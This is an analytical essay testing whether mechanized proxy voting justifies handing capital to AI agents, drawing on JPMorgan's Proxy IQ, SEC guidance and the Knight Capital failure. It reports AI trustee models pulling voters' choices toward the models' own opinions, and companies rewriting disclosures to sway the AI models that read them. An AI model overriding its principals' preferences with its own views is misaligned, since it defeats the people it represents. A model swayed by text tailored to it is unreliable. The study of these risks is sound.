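# Limits of the proxy voting analogy for AI-managed capital

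## What is mechanized proxy voting, and what is AI-managed capital?

Proxy voting is voting at a company's meeting on behalf of someone else. A shareholder who does not want to attend grants someone an authorization, called a proxy, to vote the shares. Investment funds often own shares in so many companies that they cannot consider each vote individually. Many use mechanized proxy voting, in which they write rules, or adopt them from a specialist firm, and let software fill in and send the ballots.

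AI-managed capital means assets for which an AI agent, not a person, makes the owner's day-to-day decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without approval for each one. In both mechanized proxy voting and AI-managed capital, an owner's decisions go ahead without the owner's attention, so defenders of AI-managed capital can cite mechanized voting as a precedent. Whether it is a good precedent depends on the details of both, starting with what a shareholder gives away with a proxy.

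### What a share consists of

A share gives its holder several rights. The most obvious is the right to income, which includes dividends when the board declares them and part of whatever is left if the company winds up. Open Casebook's *The Basics*, a chapter of an online law textbook, lists the rights to vote, to sue, to see certain company information and to sell the share. When shareholders sue, they often do so on the company's behalf, against people who are liable to it. The right to information supports the others, since a shareholder who knows nothing about the company can't vote or sue effectively.

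A stockholder can have some of these rights without the others, as a Delaware case about Fox and Snap illustrates. Fox's Class A shares have no vote, apart from what the charter or the statute reserves, while each Class B share has one. Snap's publicly traded Class A shares generally have no vote, and each Class C share has ten. In 2022 both companies amended their charters to protect officers from damages claims for breach of their duty of care, and Class A holders sued. They argued that every stockholder has three fundamental powers, to vote, to sell and to sue, and that the companies could not cut back the third without a separate vote of their class. Chief Justice Seitz (2024), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, ruled against them because the ability to sue is an attribute of the stock but not one of the class-specific powers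 that trigger a class vote.

The Class A holders had income and the freedom to sell all along, so a share without a vote can still be worth owning. But they had no say when the companies narrowed their right to sue. The vote is only one part of ownership, though it gives the other parts some protection.

A proxy transfers only the right to vote. The holder can vote the shares badly, but cannot sell them, borrow against them or collect the dividends. The owner can still sell the shares or sue.

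Most people who own shares through a fund never see a proxy. They own part of the fund, the fund owns the shares, and the fund's manager decides both what the fund buys and how it votes. The manager keeps the power to trade but may delegate the voting to a proxy advisor, a firm that recommends how to vote and often casts the votes as well. The two largest are ISS and Glass Lewis. Several delegates, meaning parties that decide on an owner's behalf, therefore stand between the investor and the ballot, and mechanization usually comes in with the last of them.

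### The path of a ballot

American funds vote as much as they do partly because of how their managers have read the law. Managers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), a speech by the director of investment management at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces today's practice to a 1988 letter in which the US Department of Labor told pension managers that this duty includes voting shares. The SEC took up the same idea in a 2003 rule, and managers gradually adopted policies of voting on everything, though the SEC had not required that. The full text of the speech, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026), quotes the 2003 release as allowing a manager to refrain from voting when the cost exceeds the expected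 benefit to the client.

Suppose a fund has $1 billion invested in 3,000 companies, and each company puts ten items to a vote in a year. The fund would have 30,000 ballot items to vote on. At five minutes an item, voting would take 2,500 hours, more than one person's working year, for holdings that average about $333,000 each.

The invented fund holds many more companies than most real funds do. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) uses Glass Lewis data on 25,046 funds that voted at US companies between 2011 and 2017. The average fund held 49 companies and $82 million of their shares. But the average institution runs 44 such funds, and the largest managers face thousands of meetings. JPMorgan's asset management business, with more than $7 trillion, has over 3,000 annual meetings to analyze in the United States alone, according to Private Banker International's *JPMorgan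 ends proxy advisers*.

Suppose one of the 3,000 companies holds its annual meeting on a Friday. Some weeks earlier, it sends its shareholders a proxy statement listing the items to be voted on. These include the election of directors, usually executive pay, and perhaps a shareholder proposal. The fund receives its ballot on an electronic voting platform. The vast majority of institutions use platforms run by three firms, Broadridge, Glass Lewis and ISS. Hu and colleagues describe in detail how the Glass Lewis platform works.

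The platform fills in the ballot before anyone at the fund opens it, taking the choice for each item from the recommendations the fund subscribes to. Staff at the fund can read the research behind each recommendation, change any of the choices and submit the ballot themselves. They can also set alerts, for instance for proposals at companies in which the fund has a large stake. If nobody does anything, the platform submits the ballot unchanged on a date the fund chose beforehand, a process called auto-submission.

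Most funds set that date three days before the voting deadline, which falls one business day before the meeting. For the Friday meeting, the deadline is Thursday and the ballot goes out on Monday. Most of the remaining funds either submit as soon as the recommendation arrives or leave auto-submission off. At the meeting, the company's tabulator adds the fund's votes to everyone else's, usually one vote per share. The votes count the same whether or not anyone read the ballot, and in the Glass Lewis data only 36% of ballots were submitted by hand.

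### Benchmark and custom policies

The votes on an unopened ballot depend on the policy used to fill it in. A benchmark policy is a proxy advisor's own set of voting rules, the same for every client who uses it. A custom policy is a set of rules for one investor, which the advisor applies to each ballot.

Under its benchmark policy, for example, Glass Lewis recommends voting against any director who serves on more than five boards. A fund that finds this too strict can raise the cutoff, and one of Glass Lewis's alternative policies sets it at six.

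Rules can also include conditions. The benchmark rule on gender diversity is typically to vote against the chair of the nominating committee if the board falls below a threshold. A client could restrict the rule to companies whose shareholder returns lag behind those of their peers, direct the vote against the chair of the board when the nominating chair is not up for election, and set different thresholds for different countries. This example, which Hu and colleagues got from Glass Lewis's policy team, gives a fair sense of how much judgment a written rule can include.

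Clients who do not want to write their own rules can pick a ready-made themed policy, and votes differ considerably between policies. Glass Lewis's benchmark policy opposes directors in 2.1% of cases, compared with 18.5% for its "Public Pension" policy. On executive pay, the benchmark policy opposes 10.7% of proposals, the Public Pension policy 22.8%, and the "Climate" policy 58.3%.

About 80% of the funds in the Glass Lewis data received custom recommendations, nearly all of them tailored to the client rather than ready-made. Similarly, ISS reports that about 86% of the shares it processed for clients in 2022 fell under custom policies. Custom policies are confidential, so Hu and colleagues inferred how they differ from the benchmark by looking at auto-submitted ballots, which follow whatever policy the fund has chosen. These ballots matched the benchmark on every item 95.4% of the time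 for funds on the benchmark policy and 74.5% of the time for funds with custom policies. The first figure would be 100% if the researchers could identify auto-submission perfectly. The gap suggests that custom advice departs from the benchmark on at least one item in about a fifth of ballots. Custom policies vary widely, however, and at institutions that had made only a few small changes, 80 to 90% of auto-submitted ballots still matched the benchmark.

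The distinction affects what should count as robo-voting, which is voting almost always as a proxy advisor recommends, without separate deliberation. A fund that automatically submits every vote under the benchmark policy has adopted another firm's judgment, while a fund that does the same under a detailed custom policy has used its own judgment, but only once, before the voting season. An outsider who sees only the votes may mistake the second fund for an unusually independent voter, because its votes often differ from the benchmark.

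The benchmark itself may disappear, because Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing a single set of standard recommendations. Mondaq's *Glass Lewis to Move Away From a Single House View* says the company plans to let clients use one or more of several perspectives instead, one closer to management and others stricter on governance. Glass Lewis still used the old policy during the 2026 season, and its *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026) counted recommendations against directors under it.

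### Four steps from advice to control

"AI-managed capital" can refer to any of four steps, which give AI very different amounts of authority. Only the last two fully fit the definition. The first two are where AI is used in proxy voting.

| Step | What the AI agent decides | What the owner has handed over |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advising on votes | Which vote to recommend on each item | Nothing: a person still decides |
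| 2. Casting votes | The vote itself | The vote |
| 3. Trading within a mandate | What to buy and sell, and when | The vote's much larger neighbour, the right to sell, and the choice of what to buy with the proceeds |
| 4. Running or controlling businesses | Prices, hiring, contracts, strategy | Most of the practical control that ownership brings |

AI tools that advise on votes already exist. Banking Dive reported that JPMorgan's asset managers have replaced outside proxy advisors with an in-house AI tool to help with their votes at US companies.

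Software already casts proxy votes through auto-submission, but it applies rules that people wrote. An AI agent could use the same machinery to vote based on its own assessment of each proposal. The systems described publicly do not go that far. JPMorgan's tool produces recommendations for portfolio managers. Daly told a meeting of the New York City Bar Association in January 2026 that agents able to assess hundreds of proxy statements were a "near-term reality", and added that people would need to review the output, according to the text on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Unreviewed voting by an AI agent is best treated as a projection, though it faces few technical obstacles.

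Trading within a mandate exists in part. A mandate is the set of written limits within which a delegate may act, such as listed shares only, no borrowing, and no more than 2% of the fund in one company. Programs have long traded within such limits, but mostly to carry out decisions that a person or a fixed formula had already made. An agent that forms its own view of what the fund should own has much more discretion. Some evidence on such agents comes from tests at JPMorgan, reported by Shaw (2026) in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*. Researchers compared AI agents with the historic results of a 60-40 portfolio, the conventional mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. The agents did better every time, but the researchers could not rule out that they had in effect cheated. A model tested on past markets may have picked up from its training data what prices did next,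 so the result is weak evidence about how an agent would do with real money in a market it has not seen.

Suppose the owners of the invented fund put an AI agent in charge of trading, and the agent places 2,000 orders a day on 250 trading days a year, or 500,000 orders a year. The fund still has $1 billion in 3,000 companies and still faces 30,000 ballot items. The trading figures are also made up, and they are for an agent that trades often. One that only tracked an index would place far fewer orders.

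The idea that AI agents will run or control sizable businesses is still a projection. A company's managers could leave operating decisions to an agent, or an owner with a controlling stake could let it use that stake to choose directors and set strategy. Delaware law requires directors to be natural persons, so people would keep formal authority, the legal right to decide. The agent could still gain real authority, or actual control over decisions, if the directors approved whatever it proposed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to push firms in this direction, but they argue from incentives rather than observed cases.

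### The analogy as an argument

Reconstructed as premises and a conclusion, the case from proxy voting runs like this:

1. Owners already let rules, and firms that apply rules, decide for them on a large scale.
2. Little harm has come of it.
3. An AI agent that manages capital is a delegate of the same kind.
4. Therefore delegation to AI agents should be tolerable as well.

The first premise is common ground. Daly, who is a critic of the system, complains that there is too much of this delegation.

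The second premise is in dispute. A review on the website of ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, argues that auto-submission may improve oversight of companies, because a fund that settles routine votes in advance frees its staff to study the contentious ones. Daly argues nearly the opposite in a speech, saying that a small oligopoly of proxy advisors has gained de facto power over corporate policy without owning a share, and that ordinary investors pay for it. Neither side has really measured the harm. Hu and colleagues, whose work the ECGI review relies on, studied which ballots got attention and how far votes matched a fund's outlook, but not whether the companies ended up better run. Daly's speech contains no estimate of what investors have lost. The evidence probably supports only a weak form of the second premise, that nobody has demonstrated great harm.

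The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and voting software is a little odd as a precedent for it. The obvious precedent for whether owners can safely let someone else trade for them is the human fund manager, who has done exactly that for generations. But a human manager has a career to protect and a legal duty to the client. Voting software is closer to an AI agent in that no person need look at each decision, but it has authority over almost nothing except the vote. An AI agent at the third step would have a fund manager's authority with no person needing to review its decisions, and neither precedent covers that combination.

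An argument from analogy can survive differences, provided that they have nothing to do with why the original case turned out well. So the thing to find out is what has kept mechanized voting tolerable, and whether AI-managed capital has it too. There are four places to look:

- **How often the delegate acts.** The invented fund's 30,000 ballot items arrive on a published calendar, most of them in the spring. Its agent's 500,000 orders come throughout the year, at moments the agent picks.
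- **How much power the delegate holds.** The fund's vote goes into a count with everyone else's, and the fund owns the same shares afterwards whatever the result. An order changes what the fund owns.
- **What outsiders can see.** A cutoff of five board seats is a rule that anyone with a copy of the policy can check against the vote. An agent's order need not follow from any rule that somebody wrote down.
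- **How easily the owner can overrule the delegate.** An override is the owner's replacement or reversal of a delegate's decision. A pre-filled ballot sits on the platform until a date that the fund itself has set, and anyone with access can change it in the meantime. A market order may execute within a second, and after that the owner can only place another order, at whatever the price has become.

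## What changes when an AI system casts the votes?

An AI system can vote a fund's shares through the same process as auto-submission, with the same ballot, deadline and count. Only the way the votes are chosen differs, because the system can read the proxy statement and assess a proposal that no written rule anticipates.

With AI-managed capital, an AI agent replaces human judgment and also gets much wider authority than a vote. AI voting changes only the judgment, which helps separate the effects of the two changes. If a problem appears with AI voting but not with rule-based voting, it must come from the AI, and restricting the system's mandate won't remove it. Problems that appear only once the agent can trade or run a business come from the wider authority, and a human with the same powers might well cause them too.

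### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset managers announced a switch from proxy advisors to an in-house AI tool called Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) described it as the first such move by a major asset manager. Romanek, in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the memo behind the announcement. According to the Journal, the tool analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, gives portfolio managers recommendations and manages the votes. It covers only American companies, and Romanek points out that JPMorgan might still use proxy advisors elsewhere.

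JPMorgan had been cutting back on proxy advisors. Banking Dive reported that the bank planned to remove their recommendations from its voting systems by the end of 2024. The Journal wrote that the bank had meant to rely instead on its stewardship team, the staff who handle voting and talk to companies. Proxy IQ may therefore take over work from JPMorgan's own staff as well as from ISS and Glass Lewis.

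In most accounts, a person makes the final decision. The Daily Upside reported that portfolio managers use the tool's data to guide their votes, but the law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that JPMorgan would use AI tools to research companies and "make voting decisions". The Journal worked from the memo itself, so its version is probably more reliable. It also fits J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Responsible stewardship for better client outcomes*, in which the firm promises to vote on its "reasonable judgment" of clients' long-term interests.

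On that reading, Proxy IQ advises and people decide. In practice, the difference between advising and deciding could be small. If each of the 3,000 meetings had ten items, the portfolio managers would have 30,000 recommendations to consider, as many as the invented fund has ballot items. They would keep formal authority over every vote, but if they approved nearly every recommendation, the tool would in effect be deciding the votes.

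Outlets also give different figures for the money involved, mostly because they count different things. Fortune's figure of more than $7 trillion is for client assets, which in JPMorgan's accounts include money that the bank holds or administers but doesn't manage. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* gives $4.5 trillion, the total managed by the whole asset and wealth management division. Paul, Weiss puts the asset management arm alone at about $4 trillion. Banking Dive's figure of over $3 trillion, in more than 11,000 portfolios at the end of 2024, is for Spectrum, the internal platform that hosts Proxy IQ. None of these figures measures the American shares that the tool covers.

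These accounts date from the launch, before the spring meetings, so they mostly describe what was planned. There seems to be no public tally of what Proxy IQ recommended in the 2026 season, or of how often portfolio managers voted differently. Results for the whole market can't substitute for one. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, reports that support for executive pay averaged 91.4%, and that ISS's influence on pay votes continued to decline. But that decline began before Proxy IQ, and Westcott attributes the high support to investors' view that pay matched performance, helped by a strong stock market.

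### What AI adds to the old problems

Other managers are leaving the proxy advisors too, though not always for AI. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that Wells Fargo's wealth and investment management division replaced ISS with an internal voting system in the same month as JPMorgan's announcement. The firm Tumelo launched an AI research platform for managers who want to do something similar. Its co-founder Will Goodwin argues that stewardship teams can't keep up, because thousands of meetings fall in a short period and research sometimes arrives only days before the vote.

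Glass Lewis plans to drop its single benchmark. ESG Today connects the plan to growing differences between American and European investors over sustainability and how to engage with companies. If the plan goes ahead, it will also lead more votes to follow private assessments and fewer to follow one standard that everybody in the market knows.

Rob Hardy, who used to run stewardship at JPMorgan's asset management arm, told IPE that AI could help with the "boring and routine stuff" in proxy voting. Hardy also worries that managers will use it as an excuse to cut stewardship staff, and says they originally turned to proxy advisors to save money. Many managers feel obliged to vote, but hardly anyone wants to pay for doing it well, so any cheap delegate will look attractive, whether or not it is an AI. Hardy advises asset owners to ask which votes a manager automates, which ones a person always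 reviews, and what triggers a review.

However, AI does bring a new problem, because companies can tailor what they write to the models that read it. Ervine (2026), in *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform, "Proxy IQ"*, tells companies that it is now more important than ever to "draft for the 'bots'". The advice Ervine passes on from a 2025 conference includes checking how a disclosure performs in AI models and using fewer words such as "might" and "possible", which may lead a model to predict weak performance.

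A rule to vote against directors with more than five board seats gives the same result however well the company writes. A language model's assessment of a pay plan may depend on the wording, and the company that wants the plan approved writes the text that the model reads. Companies can persuade human analysts too, but they can't try fifty drafts on an ISS analyst before filing. They can do that with a language model, at least if they have access to one similar to the investor's. The weakness would remain if the same model were trading, because it comes from how the model reads rather than what it has permission to do.

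### A model of each investor

Proxy IQ serves one manager with many clients, who don't all want the same things. Net Zero Investor reported a concern that JPMorgan's European clients may hold very different views from its American ones on subjects such as net zero and diversity. A manager with a single view of each proposal can't satisfy both groups when they disagree.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) proposes giving every investor in a fund a separate AI representative. Pass-through voting already lets investors choose how their part of the fund's shares is voted, but few take part, and most programs only let them pick from a short list of ready-made policies. An investor who supports climate proposals except in the industry they work in won't find that policy on the list. A language model that knew the investor's views could apply the exception.

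The model estimates the probability that each investor would support a proposal, and the fund weights these estimates by how much each investor owns:

$$\text{support} = \sum_i v_i \, \pi_i(x_i, p_k), \qquad v_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here *s* is the amount an investor has in the fund, *v* is that amount as a share of the whole fund, *x* is the model's information about the investor's preferences, and *p* is the proposal. The function *π* gives the probability that the investor would vote for *p*.

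Suppose that a fund has three investors, and that a company asks its shareholders to approve a climate report.

| Investor | Amount in the fund | Weight | Estimated probability of support | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $60,000 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Ben | $30,000 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Carla | $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Total | $100,000 | 1.0 | | 0.51 |

Fulay and colleagues leave open whether the fund should split its votes in proportion to estimated support or cast them all with the majority. With estimated support at 51%, a fund holding 1,000 shares in the company would cast 510 votes for the report and 490 against under the first approach, and all 1,000 for it under the second.

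They also allow the fund to round each investor's probability to a yes or a no before adding up support. Ana then counts as a no, Ben and Carla count as yeses, and support falls to 40%. A fund that votes with the majority would cast all 1,000 votes against the report, though nobody's preferences have changed. A small error in the model's estimates can have the same effect. If the model had estimated Ana's probability at 0.25 instead of 0.30, unrounded support would have been 48%, which is also short of a majority. Someone has to choose whether to round and which voting rule to use, and those choices can decide the vote.

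The probabilities can come from a general language model prompted with a description of the investor, or from a model trained further on investors' past choices. This training may improve accuracy, but a model trained only on environmental votes might predict votes on mergers poorly. Fulay and colleagues recommend asking investors both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and updating the answers over time. Investors would get a notice of each vote with the reasons for it, and could correct the representative.

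The paper is a proposal with no experiment. It relies on earlier findings that language models can predict people's survey answers and their votes on policy statements fairly well. Fulay and colleagues suggest collecting real investors' votes on existing proposals and comparing those votes with the predictions, which seems like the right test.

One reason for caution is that a model has to fill in whatever an investor leaves out. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, treat this mathematically. They represent a person's preference as a number, θ, and the model's prior assumption about people in general as another number, μ. On average, the representative then acts on a mixture of the two:

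$$E[\theta'] = \lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\mu$$

The weight λ on the person's actual view rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Suppose an investor's support for climate measures is 80 out of 100, the model's prior is 40, and λ is one half. The representative will then act as if that support were 60.

Revealing more takes effort, and Chen and colleagues assume that revealing everything would take infinite effort, so nobody in their model does it. They analyze two people who make a joint decision through such representatives. The two compete and reveal more when they are on opposite sides of the prior, but when they are on the same side, each is tempted to leave the explaining to the other.

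An investor in a large fund has far less influence on the outcome than either of those two people, and so has less reason to explain anything. If most investors say little, most representatives will stay close to the prior. This error pulls them all towards the same point, so it doesn't cancel out across a million investors as random errors largely would.

### Copying preferences or serving interests

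Fulay and colleagues also suggest that a representative could eventually vote as the investor would with more time and knowledge. This differs from predicting the investor's actual vote. Political theorists call a representative who votes as constituents would a delegate, and one who acts on an independent judgment of their interests a trustee. Because "delegate" can also mean anyone who decides for an owner, "copying delegate" is a clearer name for a representative who votes as constituents would.

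Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested how much the choice matters. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, then asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) to vote on public policies on these people's behalf. The results cover ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as the safety of genetically modified food. The researchers also asked each model for its own position, with no voter in the prompt, and called this the model's default.

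For the copying delegate, a model simply predicted how the person would vote. For the trustee, it scored how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no. In one version it gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores like this:

$$U(\text{yes}) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t \, u_t(\text{yes})$$

The models scored yes and no for each of six periods, and the trustee voted for whichever had the higher weighted total. Each period's weight is α times that of the period before, so a lower α makes the future count less. Suppose yes scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each of the other five, while no scores 60 in the first and 50 in each of the others. If α is 1, all periods count equally, and yes wins by 340 to 310. If α is 0.3, no wins by about 81 to 66. In another version, the models gave just one short-term and one long-term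 score.

The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched the model's default. The trustee here is the one that gives the most weight to the long term.

| | Copying delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
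| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

When the models voted based on people's long-term interests, their votes moved towards the models' own opinions. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was largest for voters whose views differed most from the models'. A trustee of this kind would often vote against a Republican's views, supposedly in that person's long-term interest.

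On the five policies with an expert consensus, trustees mostly moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit, since a trustee might save people from badly informed choices. But every model's default already agreed with the experts on all five policies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trustees were using expert knowledge or just moving towards their defaults again. Testing this would require a policy on which a model's default contradicts the experts.

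Another limit is that the voters are imaginary, so nobody could check whether the copying delegate predicted them correctly or whether the trustee served them well. The models are also old by now, and they voted on issues such as immigration rather than matters such as the choice of an auditor, so the size of the effect in proxy voting could be quite different. Still, all four models moved in the same direction on the contested policies, so the pull towards the default is unlikely to be a quirk of one system.

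Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of AI trustees could concentrate power in the companies that supply the models. Proxy advisors have long faced the same complaint about their benchmark voting policies. If many managers built their voting tools on the same few models, leaving ISS and Glass Lewis might replace one source of uniform votes with another.

This problem also comes from the AI, not from the breadth of its authority. It may even be worse in voting than in trading, because an agent voting in someone's best interest must first decide what that interest is. An agent whose only goal is a high return has a fairly clear target, and its owner can compare the results with the market.

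### Who is responsible for the vote

In American law, a firm that manages a fund's money is an investment adviser and owes the fund a fiduciary duty when it votes the fund's shares. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (release IA-7041, early December 2026) sets out what this duty involves. An adviser with voting authority must reasonably understand the client's objectives and vote in the client's best interest. It should investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. It must also disclose conflicts of interest and get the client's informed consent to them.

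By default, an adviser is closer to a trustee than to a copying delegate. It must serve the client's interest, starting from the client's objectives rather than its own opinions. A voting tool that drifted towards a model's default would be a poor way to meet that duty.

Daly, the SEC's director of investment management, encouraged the use of AI in the January 2026 speech. Daly described agents that compare proxy statements with an adviser's "expressed values" and recommend votes at almost no cost. But advisers would have to train the agents, review the output, and consider transparency, auditability and their fiduciary duties. Daly said that AI done right "enhances—not replaces—human judgment". These were Daly's own views and don't bind the Commission.

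In the same speech, Daly asked whether an adviser who routinely follows a proxy advisor's standard recommendations without independent analysis has made a reasonable inquiry into the client's objectives. Daly's answer was "maybe". An adviser who routinely approved an AI tool's recommendations would face much the same question, and owning the tool wouldn't obviously help show that the inquiry was reasonable.

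The adviser also stays responsible when someone else supplies the advice. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins made this point about proxy advisory firms on December 3. His reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to AI software, though he was not talking about AI, because an in-house tool is part of the adviser's own operation, while a proxy advisor is a separate firm that a client could sue or dismiss. If Proxy IQ misreads a merger proposal and a portfolio manager approves the recommendation, JPMorgan is responsible.

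Responsibility is less clear when each investor has an AI representative. Fulay, Demir and colleagues call the legal framework for AI proxy voting uncertain and note that people may find it hard to contest an algorithm's decision. Suppose Ana's representative votes against her wishes because she answered only two questions when she signed up. The fund could reply that she agreed to the arrangement. The strength of that defense would probably depend on what the fund had told her about how the representative decides votes her answers don't cover.

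Under the new guidance, an adviser and a client can agree on how much voting authority the adviser has, provided that the adviser fully discloses the arrangement and the client gives informed consent. They can agree that the adviser won't vote at all, or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested board elections. They can also agree that the adviser will only vote "abstain", which helps companies reach a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. The SEC cites an estimate that about 3% of meetings would miss their quorum if index funds didn't take part.

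*SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) lists further options, including pass-through voting and mirror voting, in which a fund casts its votes in the same proportions as other shareholders. If the contract doesn't mention voting but gives the adviser broad discretion, the SEC treats voting authority as implied. An owner who wants to keep the vote, or keep it away from an AI tool, therefore has to put that in the contract.

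An adviser who wanted to let an AI agent trade a client's assets couldn't rely on the SEC's guidance, even though it describes arrangements in which owner and delegate agree in writing on what the delegate may do. In a footnote, the SEC limits the guidance to proxy voting and says that it is not a general interpretation of fiduciary duty in other contexts. The arrangements it describes also all reduce what the adviser decides, whereas an owner who hands capital to an AI agent gives a delegate more to decide.

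## What difference does it make that voting is occasional and investing is continuous?

An AI system that votes must follow the calendar of company meetings, as voting by a written rule does, while an AI agent that trades can place an order whenever the market is open. Automatic voting is easy to accept in large part because of that calendar, so its absence matters when investors delegate trading.

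### What the voting calendar provides

A fund has weeks between a company's proxy statement and its meeting to notice that its policy has produced an odd vote and change it. After the meeting, the company publishes the result, and the fund usually has months to revise its policy before the next busy season. Proxy advisors also update their policies in this interval, normally once a year.

This safeguard is weaker than it sounds. The calendar gives people time to review votes, but they may not use it, and funds in the Glass Lewis data left most ballots to auto-submission. If someone enters a limit of three board seats instead of five, the software could apply the wrong limit at hundreds of companies within a few weeks in spring, before anyone has learned from the first results. Revising the policy helps only with recurring questions, such as director elections and executive pay, and can't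 undo a merger that shareholders approved by mistake.

Still, the mistakes stop when the season does. In the meantime, a wrong vote at one company doesn't affect the next company's ballot.

### Errors that build on each other

Suppose the invented fund's voting rule and its AI agent both get 1% of their decisions wrong. The rule votes on 30,000 ballot items a year and gets 300 wrong. The agent places 2,000 orders a day and gets 20 wrong, so 100 wrong orders go through before a weekly review.

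The agent makes fewer errors between reviews, with 100 wrong orders compared with 300 wrong votes. But the wrong votes are spread across separate ballots and are likely to change very few of the results. A wrong order changes what the fund owns, and the agent bases its next decision on those changed holdings.

Suppose the fund holds $10 million of one company's shares, the agent wants $15 million, and a data feed has stopped reporting completed purchases. The agent buys $5 million more. Its records still show $10 million, so it buys another $5 million, and repeats this three more times. The fund now holds $35 million, well over a limit of 2% of the fund, although each order was correct according to the agent's records. Meanwhile, other traders have noticed a persistent buyer and raised their prices. To get back to $15 million, the fund has to sell $20 million, probably for less than it paid.

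Smaller errors can do as much damage if they last. If a fault costs the fund 0.02% of its value every day, the loss over 250 trading days is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0002)^{250} \approx 4.9\%$$

Simply adding up the daily losses would give 5%. The compounded figure is slightly lower because each loss comes out of a smaller fund. For a fund that starts with $1 billion, the amount lost depends on when somebody finds the fault:

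| Fault found after | Loss by then |
|---|---|
| 1 day | $0.2 million |
| 1 week (5 trading days) | $1.0 million |
| 1 month (21 trading days) | $4.2 million |
| 1 quarter (63 trading days) | $12.5 million |
| 1 year (250 trading days) | $48.8 million |

Finding it is hard, because share prices move far more than 0.02% a day. Suppose that the fund's value moves at random with a standard deviation of 1% a day. Over *n* days the steady loss grows to about 0.02*n*%, while the random movement grows only with the square root of *n*. The loss reaches two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance, when

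$$0.02\,n = 2\sqrt{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 10{,}000$$

That is 40 years of trading. Comparing the fund with an index of similar shares shortens the time considerably. If the gap between the two has a standard deviation of only 0.1% a day, the same calculation gives 100 days, by which time the fund has lost about $20 million.

### Knight Capital and the flash crash

Automated trading went badly wrong in two well-documented cases before today's language models existed. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to market.

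The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how it happened. Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still had an old function, unused since 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed the order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old function. So when 212 small customer orders came in, the server kept sending out orders even after the customers' orders were complete.

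In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved over 10%, so other traders got the wrong prices too.

Knight had chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there as well. No automatic limit stopped the orders, so they continued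 until Knight itself stopped sending them. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

Knight also had ten months to learn from an earlier error, about as long as a fund gets between voting seasons. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

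On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported. This "flash crash" did not require faulty code. Regulators drew attention to one firm that sold but did not buy E-Mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m. According to the final report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the firm's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. As fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, and the program sold faster.

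The blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints the lessons that the regulators' staff drew. One is that high trading volume doesn't reliably mean there are plenty of willing buyers. Another is that many firms' automatic pauses made sense for each firm but helped cause a loss of liquidity when many firms withdrew at once.

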